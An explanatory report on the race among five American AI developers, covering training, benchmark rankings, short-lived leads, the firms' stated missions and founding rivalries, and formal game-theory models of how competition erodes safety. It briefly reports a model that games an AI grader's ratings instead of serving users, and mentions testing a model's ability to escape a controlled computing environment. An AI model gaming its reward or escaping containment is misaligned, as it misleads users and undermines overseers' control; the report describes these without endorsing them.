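# The competition between OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI to build the most capable AI models

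## The five companies and how their lead is measured

Five American companies, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models write software, carry out research tasks and operate computers. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability reached so far, and the companies that train them are frontier developers. The competition took its present form after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Chinese companies also compete, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months.

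The competition matters for safety because a rival may release a model first while a company is still doing safety work. The pressure this creates depends partly on how close the companies are and how long any of them keeps a lead.

| Company | Parent or owner | Main models | Main sources of money | Main sources of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it; Microsoft and other investors hold shares | GPT | Subscriptions, business customers, investors | Nvidia, mostly through cloud companies |
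| Google | Alphabet; Google DeepMind is its AI laboratory | Gemini | Advertising, cloud services | Its own TPU chips |
| Meta | Public company under Mark Zuckerberg's voting control | Muse, earlier Llama | Advertising | Nvidia, AMD, some of its own |
| Anthropic | Public-benefit corporation; Amazon and Google hold stakes | Claude | Business customers, developers, investors | Amazon, Google, Nvidia |
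| xAI | SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company | Grok | SpaceX and its investors | Nvidia, in its own data centres |

Google and Meta can pay for models out of advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on customers and investors, who can go elsewhere. Google also owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with chips, even though the two compete.

### How a frontier model is made

A model begins as a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the company feeds it trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from web pages, books and code. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program measures the error as −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the actual next token. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the error. Training compute, the total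 amount of calculation, is roughly 6 × N × D operations for N active parameters and D tokens. Training a network of 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in about a month.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, such as fixing a bug in a program. A grader, often a set of automatic tests or another model, scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. Companies rely on this stage to make agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. According to Epoch AI, AI progress on its own index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, which roughly coincides with the growing use of reinforcement learning. Progress on the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, accelerated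 by 40 percent in October 2024.

The method's weakness is that a model learns whatever the grader rewards. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds OpenAI's newest model very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

Testing overlaps with training. Staff and outside testers measure the model's abilities and look for dangerous ones, following the company's safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The results go into a system card, a report released with the model. Anthropic tested its latest model for dangerous behaviour and for the ability to escape a controlled computing environment, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. OpenAI rated both its November models "critical" for cybersecurity risk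 and "high" for biology and chemistry. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also its first public model rated "high" for the ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

A company's own staff often use a model before customers get it. This practice, called internal deployment, can last as long as the company likes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes engineers using the model before release to finish software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. Mint also reports that more than 1,000 AI agents helped build a working operating system in eight days. A developer therefore benefits from a new model, and takes on some of its risks, before outsiders can rank it.

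Companies increasingly release models in steps. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Anthropic sells Fable to everyone with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and offers Mythos to organisations that pass its checks. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI likewise restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

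Companies seem to take about half a year to release a model after they finish collecting its data. TecAdmin (2026), a site for software developers, lists 18 May 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. Fable 5.2 has a June cutoff and was released on 9 November. These dates don't show how either company divided the months between training and testing, though testing is the easier part to shorten once a model is finished.

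### How one model is ranked above another

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score models. Each one tests a limited range of abilities (FrontierMath tests mathematics, and ARC-AGI tests solving unfamiliar puzzles), so rankings usually combine scores from many benchmarks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, borrows its method from school examinations in which different pupils sit different papers. Epoch assumes that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is then

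score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Epoch finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores it has, and puts the capabilities on a common scale. This lets it compare two models tested on different benchmarks by using other models that were tested on both. The curve is almost flat near 100 percent, so scores on an easy benchmark are weak evidence of which of two strong models is better.

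Scores on the ECI are uncertain by several points. In the data behind Epoch AI's analysis of the acceleration, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is about seven points wide, and Epoch AI compares eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. Some of the uncertainty probably affects all models alike, which makes comparisons between two models more reliable than the intervals suggest, but a lead of one or two points is still weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

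Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, chooses the weights in its Intelligence Index by hand. Version 5, published on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), uses nine benchmarks and gives a quarter of the weight each to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Private questions or held-out answers make up 60 percent of the index, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

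The choice of weights can decide which model leads when scores are close. Claude Opus 5.5 led that index with 58 points to GPT-6 Astra's 57. Opus led 68 to 64 on HLE-Diamond, an exam of 1,000 difficult questions with a weight of 10 percent. It trailed 59 to 63 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work at the command line. Moving the exam's 10 percent weight to the science test would have cut Opus's one-point lead by 0.8 points.

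Effort settings affect scores even more. They let a user have a model reason for longer before it answers, at a higher price. Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5.5 at 35 on low effort and 58 on maximum, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. Epoch now takes each model's best result across all settings, according to AIgazine.

Developers' own tables need more care because the developer chooses the tests, the rivals and the settings. OpenAI's launch material put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) notes that Fable's results exclude nine tasks on which a fallback model took over. thezvi calls the cost comparison the most extreme of OpenAI's charts and assumes that OpenAI,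 for no good reason, showed Fable at its maximum setting.

Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol'a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ* shows that Google compared its mid-priced Gemini 4 Neon with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, neither of which is its maker's top model. Neon still trailed Opus on two coding tests.

Tests with similar names can also differ. Gemini 4 Argon scored 78 percent on AutomationBench-AA, the variant that Artificial Analysis runs. Google's stronger Gemini 4 Carbon scored only 53.9 percent on AutomationBench, according to an Anthropic table reproduced by TecAdmin. Vendors' figures can still be accurate. Anthropic reports a score of 45.5 percent for Opus 5.5 on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, and Artificial Analysis measured 46 percent.

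Even independent indexes change their tests, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. In its September revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that the best models had saturated, and added harder private tests. With version 5 in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) grew from 3 points to 12. Much of that increase came from the change in tests, and anyone who plotted the two versions as one line would mistake it for a sudden collapse of the open models. Epoch also changes the inputs to its index, the ECI, which uses seven of the benchmarks that it announced in July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

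### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus displaced it in February 2024. Epoch AI finds that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports from Epoch's data that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

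The count tracks models, so a company that replaces its own leading model ends one tenure and starts another. A company can therefore stay in first place for longer than seven weeks. Some of the 17 changes may also be noise, because the intervals are wide.

The lead kept changing in the autumn of 2026. Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index on 27 October. Gemini 4 Carbon then overtook it, and PYMNTS reported that Fable 5.2 passed Carbon in the week of Fable's release, so Google's lead lasted less than three weeks. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 12 new models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 from the four companies in the year to that date. Of the 44, OpenAI released 14, Anthropic 12, Google 11 and Meta 7. The count excludes xAI.

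On this record, a company that held back a leading model for two months of extra testing would more likely than not find a different model in first place when it finished. That is a real reason to hurry, but first place is also worth less when it lasts so briefly, and many customers would hardly notice the change. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi judges that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

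### The standing at the start of December 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models within ten days in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th. Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October as its strongest model (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). It opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). On the 17th, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it describes as its model for the hardest projects (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Google followed a day later with Gemini 4 Neon, a faster model for complex coding and analysis (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

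The table lists scores on version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index and rankings on Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The index scores come from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) and, for Neon, from Google's figures. The Arena rankings are for 16 to 22 November and come from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

| Model | Company | General release | Artificial Analysis index | Arena, overall |
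|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 65 | 7th |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | 62 | Outside the top ten |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November | 61 | 3rd |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November | 60 | 1st |

Anthropic leads on the index only when Fable runs at its highest setting. In the last week of November, thezvi noted that with Fable one step below maximum "everyone is tied at 62", and that Astra and Fable are level on Epoch's ECI. OpenAI has the advantage on cost. Mynavi News puts Astra at $4.00 per index task, against $6.24 for its predecessor. OpenAI also cut Astra's list price to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same prices Anthropic had begun charging for Fable eight days earlier.

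Arena's voters slightly prefer Google's Carbon, which has 1527 points to Fable's 1503. Under the standard Elo formula, a 24-point lead means Carbon would win about 53 of 100 direct comparisons with Fable. Fable ranks first on Arena's separate leaderboard for web-page design. Another benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from eleven fields that its makers consider the most valuable for frontier models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on this benchmark but calls it bad at software engineering.

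Meta is close behind on some of these measures. Its Muse Wonder model was fourth on Arena, ahead of every Anthropic model, and in October Artificial Analysis ranked it first on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents. Meta's newest release, Muse Ember, is less ambitious. PYMNTS describes it as a model for repetitive agent tasks, priced at $0.10 per million input tokens. xAI has no model in Arena's overall top ten, and Grok led none of the nine benchmarks in the October index.

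All these tables rank models that outsiders can use, but the companies also have stronger models they have not released. Google had Carbon for at least 13 days before its general release, when only cyber defenders had access to a preview, and Anthropic's engineers were already working with Fable 5.2 before 9 November. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has examined unreleased models inside Anthropic. A company that trails in these tables may therefore have a better unreleased model than its rivals, without their knowing it.

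## What each company says it is building, and why

All five companies describe their current models as steps towards something much more capable. Most call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, or superintelligence, which would do that work better than any person. The companies don't agree on what these terms mean, and some never define them.

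### Goals and definitions

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter adds that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else reach that outcome.

OpenAI has also used other tests for AGI. A 2023 contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit, according to press reports cited in *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches. In April 2026 the companies rewrote their deal so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept"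 and said he personally thought OpenAI had reached it. Tech Trenches points out that the launch material left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. GDPval is probably the closest thing OpenAI has to a measure of AGI as its Charter defines it.

OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, meaning a system that handles entire research projects by itself (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has already reached an earlier goal, a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI's safety reason for going further is that an automated researcher could also work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. OpenAI admits in the same document that it doesn't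 yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. There is also a commercial reason. OpenAI's finance chief writes in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the next generation of research and computing.

OpenAI has changed the wording of its mission over time. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the removal of the word "safely" to the company's for-profit restructuring. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* traces the change to a tax form that OpenAI filed for 2024. The removal of one word from a tax form is weak evidence of how OpenAI behaves, and the company writes about safety at length elsewhere. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman, Brockman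 and OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Google DeepMind says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Its head, Demis Hassabis, has long presented artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a tool for science, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2023 DeepMind researchers, including co-founder Shane Legg, proposed a scale for AGI instead of a single threshold. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a superhuman one outperforms everyone. A system's rating depends on what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

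Meta's goal is "personal superintelligence". In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg describes an assistant that knows its users deeply, helps them with their own goals and runs on devices such as glasses. By contrast, he says, others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. He gives no test for when a system would count as superintelligent. The assistant he describes would also suit Meta's business, which makes its money from advertising to consumers.

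Anthropic mostly writes about "transformative AI". Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company's mission is to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through such AI. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares AI's possible impact with that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and mentions systems that equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks. These descriptions convey scale but don't set a threshold that a model could be tested against.

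xAI says that it wants to understand the universe. When he launched the company in July 2023, Musk promised "a good AGI" with that purpose, as McBride and Metz (2023) report in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*. The company's current page, SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe*, has a more modest mission, to build AI tools that help researchers solve hard problems and develop new technologies. It offers no definition of AGI.

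The five companies have no agreed definition of AGI. A system that matched the median professional at most desk work, but needed a person to check on it every hour, would count as "competent AGI" on Google DeepMind's scale but would not be autonomous enough to meet OpenAI's definition. Any of the companies could announce that it had built AGI, as Brockman nearly did, and its rivals would have no reason to stop competing.

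### How distrust of one leader produced the next competitor

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A month later Altman proposed a mission of creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, with safety as a first-class requirement. The founders announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that December.

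Musk tells a more personal story. He testified in April 2026 that Google's co-founder Larry Page had said it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans so long as the AI survived, and had called him a "speciesist" for objecting. Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and settled on an open-source nonprofit, according to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He was suing OpenAI for betraying that nonprofit mission when he testified, so he had an interest in telling the story this way. The emails the founders wrote at the time are better evidence, and they show the same fear. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever said Musk worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of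 mistrust*.

The emails also show that the competition sped up as soon as there was a second competitor. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid sounding hopeless next to Google and Facebook. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Ten weeks later, Musk asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. In January, an unnamed correspondent had warned him that OpenAI's plan to give away its technology might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI.

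Anthropic came next, founded in January 2021 by former OpenAI researchers led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, according to EA Crux Project's *Anthropic*. Anthropic's published reasons are less pointed than the OpenAI emails. The company says it would rather have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than leave it to "developers less focused on safety", without naming any. But its founders had worked for one leading developer and chose to build another. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between the two companies for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models.

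Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board a few years later, and started xAI after reportedly becoming unhappy with OpenAI's direction, according to DW's *AI Lexicon — X* (2024). In March 2023 he signed a call for a six-month pause on some AI development. In July he launched xAI, which he said was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. Kyle Kosic, one of xAI's first employees, came from OpenAI, and McBride and Metz quote him calling monopolisation "by a couple of entities" the biggest danger of AI. At the 2026 trial Musk argued that AI had to be kept away from people trying to make money on it. Axios's *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he later acknowledged that xAI is for-profit.

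OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each started by founders who wanted an alternative to an existing leader, and Musk helped found two of them. The founders' sincerity is hard to judge. Altman's proposal to build the first general AI was also a very ambitious business plan, and a worthy mission helps with hiring. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman wrote of DeepMind's offers, "They unfortunately dont have 'do the right thing' on their side". But even if the founders were sincere, each group responded to a leader it didn't trust by adding a competitor, and within about five years OpenAI had itself become a leader that others wanted an alternative to.

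### Anthropic's case for joining the race

Anthropic has set out the reasoning more fully than its rivals. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, and it may be very dangerous.
2. It is therefore better if developers who care most about safety are at the frontier.
3. Staying there means training models about as capable as anyone's, so Anthropic has to compete for money, staff and customers.

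In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls its decision to build advanced AI "a calculated bet". OpenAI had similarly argued in its Charter that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

Anthropic relies on the assumption that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part. This looked safe in 2021, when OpenAI and Google were both training larger models, and the launch of ChatGPT supports it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, but the public boom in chatbots began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. However, safety research depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives, which the assumption doesn't address, and one more company can bring that date forward even if it can't prevent the outcome. The assumption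 also gets weaker as Anthropic grows. In 2021 Anthropic could treat the pace as set by others. By December 2026 it had the highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis index, and its rivals could point to Anthropic as the reason powerful AI was coming regardless.

The main argument for having safety-minded developers at the frontier is that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic argues that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Its examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself using a written set of principles, and debate, in which models argue opposing sides for a judge. If large models prove very dangerous, Anthropic expects convincing evidence of this to come only from work on large models. It also says that safety researchers need more than ordinary customer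 access to other companies' models, because they have to examine a model's internal workings and retrain it. This is a reasonable argument, but a developer could give outsiders deeper access than it gives customers, and METR's work on unreleased models inside Anthropic shows that some of this is possible.

A bigger difficulty is that the companies decide for themselves who counts as safety-minded. Altman and Musk considered themselves safety-minded in 2015. So did xAI's founders, who planned to make AI safe by making it "maximally curious" and truth-seeking, according to Hawley in *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries*. Anyone who distrusts the current leaders can use the same argument to start another company. The argument works only if the newcomer is more careful than the existing companies and remains so once it depends on investors and customers.

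The weakest step in Anthropic's argument is the one from taking part to competing for first place. Its research argument requires models that aren't far behind the frontier, but not the best model on the market. Zvi, in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, reduces the argument to the claim that Anthropic must build powerful AI first, which is much stronger than what Anthropic says in its 2023 essay. In 2022 Anthropic held Claude back while it was ahead of what the public could use, and began releasing it once that gap had narrowed. A company that kept doing this would usually be a few months behind. Anthropic could answer that a company in second place can't afford to build frontier models, since customers pay most for the best one. That is a reasonable point about money, but it makes the company's safety work depend on winning.

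The strongest objection to the whole argument is that another competitor speeds everyone up. It hires researchers, attracts investment and gives every rival one more reason to release early. Models held the lead for much shorter periods after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took it from GPT-4, which is consistent with this objection. But Google and others were also catching up, so Anthropic can't account for all of the change.

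Anthropic acknowledged the danger in a 2023 essay, writing that it must avoid a situation in which safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technology. In response, it generally didn't publish research that makes models more capable, and it was cautious about demonstrating what its best models could do. It also hopes that rivals will copy its safety policies. A defender could add that one more laboratory makes little difference when Google and OpenAI are already spending billions, though this was more convincing when Anthropic was small. Anthropic's bet succeeds if its safety work, including what others adopt, is worth more than the time everyone loses because it is in the race. This can't be settled directly because nobody can observe what would have happened if its founders had stayed at OpenAI, but judging by the evidence of 2026, the loss of time is larger than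 it was when Anthropic made the bet.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI warned in its Charter that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

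Applying this requires difficult judgements about whether the rival is safety-conscious, whether it is ahead, and whether it will probably succeed within two years. The Charter doesn't name anyone to make them, so the decision falls to OpenAI, which can't see its rivals' unreleased models and has a commercial reason to find those rivals careless or behind. It is also unclear what building AGI "before we do" would mean when the lead changes every few weeks.

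The condition for OpenAI's promise to help a rival may soon be met. OpenAI expects to have its own automated AI researcher within sixteen months of December 2026, and Anthropic's best model is about level with OpenAI's. Such a researcher wouldn't by itself meet the Charter's definition of AGI, which covers most economically valuable work. But anyone at OpenAI who expects AGI to follow soon afterwards should ask whether Anthropic already qualifies for help. Brockman's view implies instead that the promise has lapsed, because no rival can reach AGI first if OpenAI already has.

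OpenAI has mentioned the promise since 2018 but has added little about how it would work. In 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the promise as a commitment to help other organisations advance safety instead of racing them late in AGI development. It presented the promise and a cap on investors' returns as two ways to keep OpenAI's incentives in line with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

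In April 2026 Altman published *Our principles*, which has no promise to step aside. He wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to giving up its own project for somebody else's. Desmarais (2026) concludes in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI will no longer step aside. But the Charter, including its promise to step aside, was still on OpenAI's website in June.

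OpenAI would now have much more to lose by keeping the promise than when it made it in 2018. It was then a nonprofit laboratory with little to sell. It is now a public benefit corporation, which must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders, but Mint notes that the board decides how to weigh them. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring. To keep the promise, the board would have to tell SoftBank and the other investors that OpenAI was going to help a rival, such as Anthropic, finish first.

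## How competition can lower safety: the formal models

The best-known formal model of an AI race includes a variable called enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival finishing first. The safety of the winning AI depends on it. OpenAI's board, for example, would find its promise to step aside easier to keep if its enmity were low. Economists and game theorists have built many other models since that one. All these models can show when a company would benefit from carelessness, and so what evidence to look for, but they can't show that competition has made a particular company less careful.

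### The race in its simplest form

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model works as follows:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, so precautions cost a team speed.
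- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. With e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that would lose its investors by coming second has high enmity in this sense, even if its managers get on well with the rival's.

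Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. It then expects a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects s(1 − e). Staying behind is at least as good when

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

In the paper's model, the leader chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win, which is s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

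With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. With enmity of 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 percent. The follower then gains nothing by overtaking, because winning with a safety of 0.2 is worth 0.2 to it, the same as staying behind (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower could win with a safety of 0.3, which is worth more to it than the 0.25 it would get by staying behind. The leader's extra caution would therefore lower the winner's safety from 0.4 to 0.3.

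In a race to the bottom, one team cuts its precautions, the other cuts its own in response, and this continues until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. With enmity of 1, the leader accepts an 80 percent chance of a disaster that would ruin it too, because the alternative is to let the follower win with even fewer precautions. In the model, the teams cannot agree to build nothing.

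For real companies, the closest equivalent to Δ is probably lead time. A company that is seven weeks ahead, the median lead on Epoch's index, can spend up to seven weeks on extra testing without losing first place. But the model assumes that one team wins the race once, whereas the leading companies have overtaken each other many times. A company that expects to regain the lead if it falls behind has less reason to cut its testing.

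### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all teams' capabilities. The table applies their formulas to a few settings. A higher µ means skill matters more and cutting corners helps less.

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all are public |
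|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in all of these settings. When capabilities are public, the risk rises because the average gap between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), so a larger field leaves the leader less room for safety. However, the risk can fall when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, it falls slightly, from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to win against a large field.

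Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, use a different model and also find that more competitors can make the race less safe. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number of competitors, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. When there are few firms, giving each one more resources can make the race safer, so limiting companies' chips wouldn't always reduce the risk.

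More surprisingly, the result about information suggests that public rankings could make a close race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change who wins. Once capabilities are public, a follower that is close behind knows exactly how much safety it has to cut to take the lead, and the leader has to respond.

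*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) later limited this result. It studies states racing for a dangerous military technology. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. On balance, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage makes victory much more likely. In the Armstrong model the highest score always wins, so the race is as decisive as possible. Competition for customers is less decisive, since a company in third place can still sell a great deal.

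Secrecy can also make it harder for companies to keep holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and slow down together. If each can hide its newest capabilities until release, a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a serious problem for companies that use their best models internally before releasing them.

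### Why safety research and rules may not help

In Armstrong's model, the only way to become safer is to go slower. Real companies can also pay for research that makes AI safer at any speed, which should reduce the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states and finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. A capable laggard in a very hostile contest may cut corners and use the technology sooner. If safety research makes cutting corners less dangerous, it also gives rivals more reason to do so.

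A small change to the Armstrong model shows how large this effect can be. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, research that cuts the chance of disaster by a tenth at every safety level would lower the risk from 60 to 54 percent if the leader kept its old safety level. But the follower would now find it worthwhile to overtake, so the leader has to cut its precautions until the risk reaches 64 percent, higher than before the research. In this example, research has to remove more than a quarter of the danger before the race becomes any safer. The numbers are invented, and with enmity of 1 the same research does reduce the risk, because the follower has already given up all its precautions.

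Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the incentives to develop AI responsibly may be weaker than is ideal even before competition weakens them further. They describe the companies' difficulty as a collective action problem, in which all of them might prefer more care but none wants to bear the burden alone, and the obvious remedy for such a problem is a rule that binds everyone.

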